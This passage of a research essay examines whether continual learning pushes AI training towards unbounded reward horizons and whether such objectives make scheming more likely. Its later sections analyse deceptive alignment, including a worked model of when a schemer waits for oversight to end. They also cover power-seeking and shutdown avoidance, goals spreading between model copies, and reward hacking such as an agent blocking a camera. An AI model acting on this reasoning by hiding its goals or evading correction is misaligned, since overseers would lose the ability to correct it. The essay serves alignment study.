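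| Lyft | Estimated values of drivers' times and places | Seconds | Drivers' earnings | Hours, with an undisclosed discount factor |
| Uber | Network that estimates drivers' values | One week | Completed trips | Endless in the formula, but discounted |
| Named models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Network weights, at each new release | From about a week to several months | Not shown by release schedules | Not shown by release schedules |
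| Memory kept as text | Text that the model reads | Whenever the model or user writes a note | Nothing | No credit, though a note can have effects for as long as it is kept |

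## Would more continual learning push frontier systems towards unbounded objectives?

More continual learning would probably lead developers to reward language models over longer stretches of work, but it gives them little reason to make the objective unbounded. Continual learning means that a model's weights keep changing after release. Developers decide separately whether the world resets between tasks and how far ahead an action gets credit for later rewards, and an unbounded objective depends on the last of these decisions.

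### Three separate choices

Cursor Tab's weights change every two hours or so, but each update credits a suggestion only with the reward it earned itself. Other proposals for learning in deployment don't need a long horizon either. *CLaaS* (2026) updates a language model's weights from single attempts at tasks, collected as people use it, and a developer can score each attempt separately. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that real interactions rarely supply a numerical reward, so its method draws lessons from text, such as error messages, and trains them into the next version of the model. This kind of learning could go on forever without any sum of rewards to maximize.

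Conversely, an agent whose weights never change can have an objective that spans a whole session of attempts. In *Actions Should EARN Their Credit* (2026), such an agent attempts the same task *K* times. The environment resets before each attempt, and only the agent's memory carries over. The goal is to maximize the expected average score over the last *W* attempts. If *K* is 10 and *W* is 2, the first eight scores don't count, so the agent should use those attempts to find out whatever will help in the last two.

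Whether training includes resets doesn't determine how far ahead an agent's objective extends, either. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) trained a language model in sessions where the conversation, files and memory carried over from task to task. One version of the training gave the model's work on each task some credit for results on later tasks, and another gave it none. Conversely, Farrahi and Mahmood let credit continue across resets. In one test with a simulated hopping robot, their continuing algorithm earned more reward per step than the episodic one in most runs, but much less per episode.

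### Why deployed systems might never stop learning

Behdin and colleagues make the case for updating weights after release. They call a deployment *measurable* if the agent has limited capacity or resources but still receives a signal of how well it is doing. In most such deployments, they argue, the agent cannot reach a policy that is best in every situation it will meet, so the best agents never stop adapting. They identify four sources of change after deployment, which make different demands on training:

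| Source of change | Example | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own actions | A recommender that keeps suggesting one kind of content changes what its users like | New updates, and a longer horizon if the later effects are to count |
| Outside events | A robot's joints wear out | New updates |
| Changing goals | A regulator revises a safety rule | A new reward function |
| Novelty | Programmers write code unlike anything in the training data | New updates |

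A developer has a reason to lengthen the horizon only if the agent's own actions have lasting effects. If a library changes its commands, Tab has to learn the new ones, but it can do so one suggestion at a time. Behdin and colleagues advise companies to ask whether their system gets continuing feedback, whether it deteriorates without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or inadequate. A company can answer yes to all three without knowing how long an action's effects last.

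Their argument relies on the *big world hypothesis*, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton put forward in 2024. It holds that in many problems the environment is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. An agent that cannot store a good response to everything should adapt to the part of the world it is in now, even if that overwrites what it learned elsewhere.

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue that even a very large model would still need to keep learning. They treat the agent as a program that runs inside its world. Their example of such a world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed local rules and can carry out any computation. A world like this is always bigger than any agent inside it, and they describe a problem in which any agent that stops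 learning performs worse than the best possible agent.

That result depends on the agent's objective. Lewandowski and colleagues use one called *interactivity*, which favours behaviour that becomes more complex while staying predictable from past experience. In their experiments, they measure it by how much continued learning reduces the agent's prediction error, compared with an agent that has stopped learning. This objective comes close to requiring endless learning by definition. The result doesn't show that a system with an ordinary reward, such as a driver's earnings, has to learn forever, and it has no bearing on how far into the future that reward should count.

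*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of reality. If this is right, an agent trained in a good enough simulation should work in the real world without further learning. The two hypotheses differ on how useful updates after release will be as models grow, but neither implies how long a reward horizon developers will choose.

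### Objections to endless learning

One of the objections Behdin and colleagues discuss is that companies already adapt their systems by retraining them. They accept that retraining is a learning rule, but reply that people usually decide when it happens, so the system cannot discover a better time or direction for an update. This limitation matters less as releases become more frequent. A developer that issues a new model every few weeks gets much of the benefit of continual learning while treating every version as a separate product.

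Another objection is that policies trained before release generalize well enough. They reply that such training provides a better starting point but covers only what a finite training phase contained. They also respond to the objection that some deployments are stable, arguing that apparent stability can be misleading. An industrial robot arm that repeats one movement seems to face a fixed task, but wear in its joints gradually makes it less accurate. In their simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a policy fixed after training fails as friction builds up, while an agent that keeps learning maintains its performance.

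The last objection is that fixed policies are safer because developers can test them thoroughly before release. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy either deteriorates or needs people to intervene, and that both are risky. This shows that fixed policies need maintenance, but not that an agent should decide for itself when to change. Cursor, whose Tab model is one of the paper's main examples, tests every new version of its Composer model before releasing it.

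### What would lengthen the horizon

The strongest push towards longer horizons comes from longer tasks. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) notes that when language models train on tasks with checkable results, the discount factor is typically 1 and the reward arrives only at the end. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same setup for agents that alternate between making tool calls and receiving the results. Task length therefore sets the horizon. Moving from hour-long tasks to month-long ones lengthens it several hundredfold without changing the algorithm.

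Naik and colleagues call some very long tasks like these "episodic in name only". Such tasks have the same difficulties as continuing ones, including rare rewards and long delays between actions and results, and Naik and colleagues expect methods that depend on episodes to do worse on them. Many of an agent's choices are also the same in both kinds of task. For example, the data-centre program recalibrates its equipment in any episode longer than about ten weeks, as an average-reward agent would.

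But a long episode still ends, and nothing that happens afterwards counts towards the return. If the only reward comes at the end and is undiscounted, a model that finishes in an hour gets the same reward as one that takes a week, whereas an average-reward agent would prefer to finish sooner.

The way people use assistants provides another push. Coding assistants and personal agents now work through one task after another in the same session, while developers usually train them on separate tasks that each start afresh. Froger and colleagues show what this can miss. In one session, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The script stayed on disk, so later tasks reused it with the same limit. Across 1,574 runs, agents succeeded 77 per cent of the time with scripts that had a fixed limit and 87 per cent of the time with scripts that checked whether they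 had retrieved everything. (The researchers did not adjust for differences between the tasks.)

To train a model for such sessions, Froger and colleagues started from a saved history of about 100,000 tokens and had the model complete six more tasks in a row. The credit for each task was

0.85 × its own reward + 0.15 × the average reward of the later tasks

The last task had only its own reward. The researchers then tested the model on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software problems, in sessions of up to 40 tasks. This training had not included software problems.

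| Additional training | Problems solved in long sessions |
|---|---|
| None | 25.6% |
| Separate tasks, each in a fresh session | 24.4% |
| Separate tasks, each after a long history | 41.3% |
| Six tasks in a row after a long history, no credit for later tasks | 39.1% |
| Six tasks in a row after a long history, some credit for later tasks | 42.0% |

Practice with long histories produced almost all of the improvement. Credit for later tasks added 2.9 percentage points here and about 2 points on each of two tests of personal assistance. The margins of error overlapped in all three cases, and Froger and colleagues call this limited evidence. Developers who want reliable assistants therefore have a good reason to stop resetting the session during training, but so far only a weak reason to add credit for later tasks.

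Some models may not even have that need. Froger and colleagues tested three large models without giving them additional training. DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 5.9 points lower on average in long sessions than on separate tasks, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored close to their separate-task results.

Commercial goals could also favour longer horizons. Behdin and colleagues name click-through rates, revenue and the acceptance of suggestions as feedback that deployed systems already have. Clicks and acceptances need only a short horizon, but revenue builds up over time. A renewed subscription can reflect months of use, so training on customer retention would reward a model for its effects over those months. Neither Cursor nor Lyft reports training on retention, although Lyft's system does optimize drivers' earnings over hours. A company can also judge its product by retention while training the model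 on something quicker to measure.

### Why long horizons are hard to train

Later rewards depend on many things besides the action a developer wants to evaluate. Suppose a model succeeds on half its tasks, independently of one another, and the developer wants to know whether a habit such as writing tidier notes raises the success rate by one percentage point. The developer would need about 20,000 tasks with the habit and 20,000 without it for the effect to be twice the typical sampling error.

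Now suppose the developer scores runs of 100 tasks by their total. If the habit helps with only one task in each run, the developer needs about two million runs of each kind to detect the benefit, because the other 99 tasks add noise. If it helps with all 100 tasks, 200 runs of each kind are enough, which is again 20,000 tasks. A long horizon therefore makes brief effects very hard to detect, but it doesn't require more tasks when an action has a lasting effect.

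A continuing task also lacks a natural point at which to assign credit. Meinert and colleagues observe that without the end of an episode, the agent has to infer when an outcome is complete and how far back its causes lie. The available methods all have limits. RUDDER learns from completed episodes how to spread a delayed reward over the steps that led to it. Backpropagation through time traces an error back through a network's earlier states, and it needs more memory and computation the further back it goes.

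An *eligibility trace* is a fading record of recent actions that share the credit for each new result, and it takes fewer computing resources. If the record fades by 5 per cent a step, an action 100 steps back gets 0.6 per cent of the credit that the latest action gets, even with no discounting. So an agent whose objective values the distant future can still fail to learn which of its actions affect that future. Meinert and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers improved an agent's long-term memory but not its long-range credit assignment, so longer context windows won't necessarily solve the problem.

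The big world hypothesis supports endless learning, but it also suggests that assigning credit over very long periods will be harder. Amii, a Canadian research institute, summarizes a 2023 talk in which Javed concluded that continual learning algorithms that need little computation are promising for big worlds. An agent with little computation for each update also has little for tracing results back to actions taken months earlier.

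Frequent updates also make it harder to learn from delayed outcomes, because policy gradient methods need data from the current policy. If Cursor updated Composer every five hours but waited 30 days to learn the outcome of an edit, it would have replaced the model 144 times by then. Jackson and colleagues say that their training signal is noisy and needs large batches even with fresh data, and that older data increases the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helps. A developer can update less often or use a method that tolerates old data, but with methods like Cursor's, faster learning favours shorter horizons.

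Froger and colleagues had sequences of up to 50 tasks but trained on six tasks at a time, because they judged that training on whole sequences with fresh data would take too much computation. Each training run still took about 25,000 hours of processor time on H200 chips, compared with 15,000 for training on separate tasks.

Behdin and colleagues concede that rewards may come too late for useful credit assignment, but suggest that an agent might still learn from differences in the estimated values of the situations it passes through, as Lyft's system does. They accept that an agent has nothing to learn from if it gets no reward at all. A robot vacuum cleaner may get a score for everything it does in a factory full of sensors, but only occasional feedback in someone's home.

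### A changing world may have no average

The average reward is a limit, and in a changing world that limit may not exist. Suppose a system earns 1 point a day in good periods and nothing in bad ones. The periods alternate, starting with a good one, and last 1, 2, 4, 8 days and so on. The average since the beginning is 1/3 at the end of every bad period and about 2/3 at the end of every good period after the first, so it never converges.

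Averaging reward over ten years is also a problem if a developer revises the reward function every few months, because the average combines scores that measured different things. The developer could average only the rewards under the current function, but then the objective would last only as long as that function.

Behdin and colleagues themselves advise against relying on average reward to evaluate deployed systems, because irreversible failures, shutdowns and users who leave for good can make the average depend on where the agent starts. They recommend more general measures such as deviation regret, which uses a horizon that the designer chooses. The most direct argument for continual learning in deployed systems therefore doesn't favour an unbounded objective.

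### Between a single task and an endless one

Developers can extend the horizon in several ways while keeping it finite. The simplest is to link a few tasks, as Froger and colleagues did, but their formula gives later tasks very little weight. Suppose that during the first of six tasks, the model could take an action that lowers its reward on that task by 0.05 and raises its reward on each of the other five by 0.2. The total gain would be twenty times the loss. But under the formula, the loss is 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.0425 and the gain is only 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, so training discourages the action.

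A developer could instead raise the discount factor, perhaps to make a model take delayed harms seriously. Meinert and colleagues consider an action that brings an immediate benefit *B* but makes a penalty *C* unavoidable *d* steps later. A discounting agent takes the action whenever *B* > γᵈ × *C*. If the benefit is 1 point and the penalty is 1,000, an agent with γ = 0.99 takes the action when the penalty is 688 or more steps away, while an agent with γ = 0.9999 takes it only when the penalty is more than about 69,000 steps away. Meinert and colleagues argue that if a system should avoid an outcome no matter when it would occur, an explicit constraint is better than an arbitrarily large penalty. A constraint would let a developer address a distant harm without also giving more weight to every other distant reward.

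A critic that predicts value beyond the end of a task would be a bigger change. Suppose a coding agent can make a tidy or a hasty bug fix, and either would pass the tests and earn 1 point. The critic predicts that the code will be worth 4 points on later tasks after the tidy fix and 3.5 after the hasty one. With a discount factor of 0.9 between tasks, the tidy fix gets a credit of 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, and the hasty one gets 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15. Training then favours the tidy fix even if every training episode contains a single task. If the developer also replaced the discount with an estimate of the average reward, the objective would have no fixed limit. Froger and colleagues' method has no critic, so its credit stops at the sixth task.

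### How to recognize a real shift

More frequent updates, longer context windows and persistent memory would not show that a developer had adopted a longer horizon. Neither would improvement within a session, which can happen without any new training. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded from their results, a faulty setup left the correct solutions in the code's hidden history. Agents discovered this during early tasks and by the third task were succeeding every time, because the session kept what they had found.

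The training procedure would give better evidence. If the update for one task used rewards from later tasks, or a prediction of them, the developer would have extended the horizon. If the procedure is secret, researchers could look for actions that lower the model's reward on its current task and raise it only on later ones. A language model might also take such actions by imitating its training data, so researchers would need to compare models trained with and without credit across tasks.

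The researchers could then vary how many tasks an investment needs to recover the reward it gives up at first. If credit stops after six tasks, a model gains nothing overall from an investment that needs twenty. If training has a long but finite horizon, the added willingness to invest should fade when recovery takes until some point beyond that horizon. An average-reward objective with an accurate critic would reward every lasting improvement, however long the recovery took.

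## Would an unbounded objective make scheming more likely?

An unbounded objective would probably make scheming somewhat more likely, because it rewards long-range planning and removes one way to train out goals that extend too far into the future. The size of the effect is unknown, since a training objective doesn't determine which goals a model learns. A schemer also has less to gain from waiting if training never ends, and a model can develop longer-term goals even if its objective stays short-term.

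### The value function as a goal

One argument is that if any part of an AI system deserves to be called its goal, it is the learned value function. The word "goal" can be just a loose way of describing a system's behaviour, but a value function is a table or network that researchers can locate and read. It ranks the situations an agent could be in, and training pushes the policy towards actions that lead to the highly ranked ones.

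The horizon of the value function would then limit how far ahead the agent's goal extends. With γ = 0.99, the agent would give up almost nothing now for power that arrives a thousand steps later. An average-reward agent has no such limit, since it accepts any finite loss for a lasting gain. On this view, the designer's choice of objective determines whether scheming could ever be worthwhile for the agent.

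The argument fits some systems better than others. A Q-learning agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, so its value function directly controls what it does. In actor-critic methods such as PPO, a separate policy (the actor) chooses the actions, and the critic only helps train it. The policy can run without the critic, so a developer can delete the critic when training ends, unless the system will keep learning after release. Some methods for training language models, including the one Froger and colleagues used, have no critic.

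### When the policy and the critic disagree

Even while the policy and the critic both exist, the policy may pursue something other than what the critic values. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with PPO on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end anyway. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent is still competent but pursues something other than what training rewarded.

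The critic had also gone wrong, but in a different way. It gave much higher values to images from the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent seeking the highest estimate would have stopped there. But the trained agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

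The same thing could happen with time instead of place. If every coin arrives in the same episode as the effort to get it, the goals "coins in this episode" and "coins at any time" fit the training equally well. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the error. By analogy, an agent might learn where its horizon ends only if early and late rewards conflict in some training episodes.

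A value function with a distant horizon can also train a policy that has no long-term goal. An average-reward critic would train the data-centre program to recalibrate its equipment, even though doing so takes about ten weeks to produce a net benefit. But the policy could learn this as a reflex, such as "recalibrate when the gauge drifts by two degrees", without representing the future.

Carlsmith contrasts "clean" and "messy" goal-directedness. A cleanly goal-directed model has something like a slot that holds its goal and a general-purpose engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. In a messy one, goals, skills, habits and beliefs are tangled together. He gives the example of two equally able workers on a factory farm. One loves animals and took the job to earn money for animal charities, and the other enjoys the work. The animal lover would probably do the job worse, because compassion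 interferes with the tasks. The argument from value functions suits clean models, but Carlsmith suspects that humans fall somewhere in the middle and that fairly advanced AI systems will too.

Experiments are therefore needed to show whether a training horizon carries over to a learned goal. None of the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, Froger and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues or Langosco and colleagues compares the goals a network learns under episodic and average-reward training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares goals under two other objectives. One maximizes expected reward over a range of environments, and the other minimizes worst-case regret, which is the largest shortfall from the best achievable reward in any one environment. The paper proves that approximately optimizing expected reward can produce goal misgeneralization, while approximately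 optimizing worst-case regret cannot. In its grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy that the theory describes. The choice of objective can therefore affect which goal an agent learns, but these results aren't evidence about the effect of the horizon, because the two objectives don't differ in horizon.

### Where goals beyond the episode come from

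Scheming requires a goal that extends past the incentivized episode, the span over which training directly penalizes a model for failing to optimize. In *Two sources of beyond-episode goals*, Carlsmith asks how a model could acquire such a goal when training does not directly call for it. His answer depends on *training-gaming*, which means aiming at whatever training rewards, in this case as a means to some other end.

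A *training-game-independent* goal arises for reasons unrelated to training-gaming. Suppose an agent earns reward for collecting gold coins, one episode at a time. If it doesn't know that other episodes exist, it earns the same reward whether its goal is "collect gold coins" or "collect gold coins in this episode", so training doesn't favour the narrower goal. When the agent later learns how its training works, it could conclude that it will collect the most coins by behaving well until nobody can modify it.

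A *training-game-dependent* goal arises because it leads to training-gaming. Suppose a scientific model has a short-term curiosity that sometimes lowers its reward. Gradient descent could replace the curiosity with a goal that fits the reward better. It could also make the curiosity long-term, if the model would then earn full reward to survive training and satisfy its curiosity afterwards.

Carlsmith is unsure that gradient descent could find this second route, because it makes tiny changes and each one has to improve the reward. He gives the example of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. No tiny change to his synapses would make him someone who plans for the distant future. But Carlsmith doesn't rule the route out, because intuitions about what small changes can do in a network with so many parameters are unreliable.

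He also weighs whether long-range goals are the default. Goals don't naturally have time limits, so a model trained to solve a maths problem in five minutes might still care whether anyone solves it later. On the other hand, training punishes such a goal whenever pursuing it reduces reward. If the model spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century, it would get no reward.

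Before a model understands its training, designers can strengthen this pressure deliberately. They can offer the coin collector a choice between coins now and more coins in a later episode, and penalize it for waiting. Carlsmith considers this a reason for optimism about goals that form early. (A model that already understands its training could pass the test by pretending.)

An unbounded objective would undermine that safeguard. If an average-reward agent can give up one coin today for five tomorrow, the designer wants it to do so. The agent isn't supposed to ignore any later reward, so the designer can't use such choices to tell an acceptable horizon from an excessive one. Training would still penalize a goal with the wrong *content*, such as valuing all gold objects, if pursuing it meant collecting fewer coins.

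Carlsmith raises the further difficulty that a model may measure time in simulated steps, words or mouse clicks instead of hours, and the relation between these and calendar time can change after training. A discount factor also applies per step, so a horizon that was short in a simulator may be long in deployment. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, which is less than seven minutes if a step lasts four seconds and more than four days if each step is an hour-long job.

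### What a longer horizon adds

Carlsmith considers training in which each episode lasts a month. The basic argument against beyond-episode goals still applies, because a month is far from a trillion years and training still penalizes a model that gives up reward within the month for something later. But he thinks longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on them would have more practice at reasoning about distant consequences and would predict them better. If building a schemer takes a whole set of future-oriented habits, and not just a new goal, this model would already have many of them. He also has a "very hazy" intuition that a model trained to care about a month or a year is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes, but says he can't justify it.

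This reasoning applies to planning that training rewards, whether or not episodes end. An average-reward critic can reward foresight over periods longer than training, so it could strengthen the same habits more than month-long episodes would. But as the recalibration reflex shows, this would happen only if the task requires planning rather than simple rules.

Carlsmith's other case is closer to how such a critic works. A company wants a model to maximize profit over several years but can't wait years for each reward, so it rewards actions that look likely to succeed. If this works, the model cares about outcomes that come after anything that affected its training. He thinks this raises the risk of scheming in another way, because the evaluations are noisy. A judge may see that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years but miss the harm to others. Training would then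 fail to distinguish a goal that includes avoiding that harm from one that doesn't. A learned critic's long-range predictions would have the same weakness.

A longer horizon also makes models that aren't schemers more dangerous. A model whose only goal is reward within the episode has little use for a plan to take control of the reward process if episodes last five minutes. But if they last a month, Carlsmith points out, it has a reason to join any attempt that would succeed within the month. With an endless objective, a model whose only goal was to maximize its reward could have nearly all of a schemer's reasons to seek power, even though that goal would match the objective exactly.

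These incentives do not require a literally infinite horizon. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers goals that are consistent with an agent's training but lead to different choices in a new situation, where it can accept or avoid shutdown. Suppose accepting is best under one such goal. The paper proves that swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for some state the agent could keep returning to makes avoiding shutdown best, provided γ is above a threshold that depends on that state. Similarly, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) shows that an action that strictly increases an agent's power when γ = 1 also does so for every γ close enough to 1. Replacing an endless objective with a very long one would therefore do little to reduce these incentives.

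A long horizon still doesn't determine how much power an agent would seek. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. A model could be slightly misaligned, for example by valuing green tea too much, without threatening anyone.

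Thorstad describes a serious kind of misalignment called *rapid swamping*, in which an agent can achieve so much of some goal that the gain outweighs the harm of disempowering people. An average-reward objective comes close to this, because any lasting gain outweighs any one-time loss, however large. But if the reward function counts the harm at every later step, the harm lowers the average too, so much depends on whether the designers' reward function does this.

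Thorstad also doubts that capable language models would pursue goals so crudely. When asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that language models can interpret a badly specified goal reasonably, but it is weak evidence about scheming, since a schemer would give the same answer.

### Where the far future leaves no trace

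Training on an endless objective can produce almost the same policy as training on a discounted one. If a process mixes quickly, meaning that the current state soon stops affecting later ones, nearly all of the difference in value between two states comes from the near future. A policy trained on average-reward values would then get almost the same updates as one trained with γ = 0.99, so there is little reason to expect different goals.

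This doubt is reasonable for many tasks, including most of Cursor Tab's. Whether a programmer accepts one suggestion has little effect on which suggestions will be useful next month, so an average-reward version of Tab would learn much the same behaviour as the existing one.

But the reason is weakest in the cases that matter most for scheming, because power is useful later only if it lasts. A model that gained control of its own servers, or avoided a permanent shutdown, would be in a different position indefinitely. Under an average-reward objective, the value of that position would differ greatly from the value of the position it would otherwise have been in. So mixing can be fast in ordinary work but slow or absent in the few situations where a model could gain lasting control. If such situations never came up in training, the objective would not directly affect the model's behaviour in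 them, which would depend on how its goals generalize.

### Waiting for training to end

A schemer behaves well in training because it expects a better opportunity later. If training never ended, that opportunity might never come. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) by Hubinger and colleagues, which introduced the idea of *deceptive alignment*, gives three conditions for it:

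- The model has an objective that extends across updates to its parameters.
- It can model the fact that training selects it for a particular objective, and it has some idea of what that objective is.
- It expects the threat of modification to go away eventually, because training ends or because of something the model does.

The paper illustrates the conditions with a small grid. Training rewards a robot for going to corner A, but the robot's own goal is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are two training episodes, followed by three in which nobody modifies the robot. If the robot goes to B in the first episode, training changes its goal and it reaches B only once, whereas if it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its goal and reaches B in all three later ones.

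If the training episodes never end, going to A forever means never reaching B, while going to B immediately at least gets the robot there once. The third condition fails, and the robot gains nothing by pretending. It would reveal its goal at the first opportunity, and training could correct it.

The paper replies that the third condition concerns what a model expects, not what is true. Even if designers never plan to stop training, a model might find a way to escape it, or wrongly believe that it had found one. A model could also think there is some chance that the updates will stop. This expectation would be reasonable, because companies run out of money, change their methods and retire products.

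A small extension of the example shows how little expectation is needed. Suppose that after each episode there is a probability *q* that oversight ends for good, and that the robot can tell when this has happened. It discounts later visits to B by γ per episode. Going to B now is worth 1 visit. Waiting is worth more if

1/(1 − γ) > 1 + 1/√q

The robot waits if its effective horizon is longer than 11 episodes when *q* is 1 in 100, or longer than 1,001 episodes when *q* is 1 in a million. If *q* is zero, no horizon is long enough. A robot that cares about its long-run average number of visits would wait for any *q* above zero, because one visit adds nothing to that average and permanent freedom raises it to 1.

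Endless training therefore protects much better against models with short-range goals than against models with unbounded ones. If an unbounded training objective produced unbounded goals, it would remove much of that protection.

Continued updates may also favour safety by changing the model's goal while it waits. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* suggests that a fully deceptive model's goal would "crystallize", because the goal no longer affects the model's behaviour and so training puts little pressure on it to change. The paper makes an exception for random drift, and endless training gives drift unlimited time. If each episode brings a 1 in 1,000 chance that updates erase the goal and a 1 in a million chance that oversight ends, the goal has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving until oversight ends. A model that understood this would have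 less reason to wait, or more reason to act against the updates themselves.

Learning in deployment also removes one sign that training is over. Updates to an ordinary release stop on a particular day, but with live training like Composer's, any conversation with a user might lead to an update. In the paper's version of the grid where the robot cannot tell which episode it is in, the robot's best policy is to go to B at random with a fixed probability. (The paper puts this probability at about 0.61, although the payoffs it describes give 5/9, or about 0.56.) At 5/9, the robot would reveal its goal during the two training episodes about 80 per cent of the time. Uncertainty about oversight can therefore expose a schemer, but some would get through, and a model could also watch for rare opportunities that are too good to be part of training.

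Carlsmith takes scheming seriously even though he generally assumes that models continue to learn from users' interactions after release. A schemer needs to avoid being modified, and the end of training is only one way for that to happen.

### Goals that change without a change of objective

Continual learning could lead to long-range goals even if each update rewarded only short-term results. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, describes three ways this might happen. It argues that all three are more dangerous if a model can drift arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested and if nobody can read what has changed.

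One way is through environments that developers didn't choose. Before release, a company can remove tasks that teach bad habits and add others that teach good ones, but after release a model learns from whatever jobs people give it. The post compares this to how lawyers who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time, and salespeople may become better at manipulation. It also cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI use. A model that learned from thousands of such jobs could become more deceptive in general, even though each reward covered only one assignment. Jobs that last for weeks might also encourage planning towards distant outcomes.

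Reflection is another way. A model that has to be both helpful and harmless will meet cases in which these goals conflict, and it may settle them by ranking one above the other. Unfamiliar situations, in which nobody has said what they want, could also prompt reflection, and some developers encourage it. Anthropic, for example, says in its constitution for its Claude models that it hopes Claude will examine its values and endorse them. The post predicts that reflection will sometimes lead to *value systematization*, in which an agent comes to see its many values as special cases of one simpler and broader value. Some people have moved in this way from everyday morality to utilitarianism. A continual learner could keep such a conclusion after the conversation ends, whereas a model without memory would lose it.

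However, reflection does not necessarily lengthen a model's horizon. Carlsmith notes that many people never systematize their values, and that many who do still choose to focus on the near term. He worries that researchers who care about the very distant future too readily assume that any rational agent would come to care about it too.

The remaining way is for goals to spread from one running copy of a model to another. Copies that share a memory file or weight updates can pass on what they have learned, including goals. The post's example is several coding agents that work from the same file of instructions. It relies on an argument by Alex Mallen that this sharing would favour a long-term desire for influence. A copy with that desire has a reason to affect what later copies value, whereas a copy that cares only about its current task has none. Some chatbot personas have already persuaded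 users to post text online that brings out the same persona in other conversations, although this still depends on people to pass the text along.

These routes could combine. A model might pick up a bad habit from its work, turn it into a general long-term goal through reflection, and write that goal into a memory that other copies read. This chain is speculative, supported mostly by analogy with people and a few early examples. But each step is possible with a single-task reward, without any developer lengthening the reward horizon, so inspecting the reward function alone would miss it.

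How the model stores what it learns affects the risk. Developers can read, filter and delete memories kept as text, but a model can copy a text file much more easily than its own weights. According to the post, shared memories that nobody can read are a greater concern. Tests before release are also likely to become less informative, it says, because a tester can't easily reproduce the months of connected experience that a deployed model would have.

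Continual learning has benefits for safety too. Developers could retrain a model soon after it misbehaved, and a readable memory would give them another way to see what it is doing. A model that remembers its past actions could also explain them better, if it was honest.

### Learning continuously with a short horizon

A model can keep learning without an unbounded objective, as Cursor Tab does. But a purely short-sighted model would perform badly at work that needs foresight. MONA, which Farquhar and colleagues tested on language models, takes the foresight from an overseer's approval of each action instead of from later rewards. They prove that when a MONA agent chooses an action, it has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to influence the current approval, so it might still learn to mislead the overseer about a single action.

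Their grid world, in which an agent can block a camera to score twice, gives the clearest evidence of how the horizon affects behavior. As the researchers lengthened the optimization horizon from a single step, the agent went from completing the task properly to blocking the camera. When they added noise to the overseer's estimates, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for the agent to perform well but too short for it to cheat.

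This suggests a compromise between MONA and ordinary training, in which the agent counts its rewards in full for the next *M* steps and then relies on the overseer's approval. Unlike a discount factor, this cuts off later rewards completely instead of shrinking them gradually. (They can still have an indirect effect, because training on later steps changes how the agent will act within its current horizon.)

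The experiment shows that a longer horizon can produce harmful strategies, but not that it produces long-range goals. The grid-world agent computed the best action for each horizon and had no goals apart from its reward.

MONA would be hard to combine with the feedback that deployed systems now use, because the overseer's approval must not depend on results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary. The model learned to convey an applicant's nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen copy's decisions came to depend on nationality. Composer's live training also relies on outcomes, such as whether an edit stays in the codebase. Cursor would have to replace them with a judgement made at the time of the edit, or treat each edit and its early feedback as a single step.

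The overseers would also have to be careful about what they learn from results. Over months of deployment, they would see which actions led to high scores and might become more likely to approve those actions. The results would then influence later versions of the model through the overseers' judgement, much as they do through a critic. Overseers who never learned from results would avoid this, but they wouldn't get better at foreseeing the effects of actions.

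The method sacrifices some performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake and later recognized as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it, because no overseer would have approved. Farquhar and colleagues intended the method for systems whose strategies people can't evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could still detect and correct.

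Carlsmith gives a reason to think the drawback may be tolerable for some work. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. A model could propose one step at a time and optimize only the immediate rating of each proposal. If the person can recognize good steps but not invent them, the model will do best by proposing steps that really lead to the money. He thinks much AI safety research could work this way, for example short experiments and code checks. But he warns that such a model may be less competitive than one trained directly on long-term results, and that someone could fairly easily turn it into a long-term optimizer.

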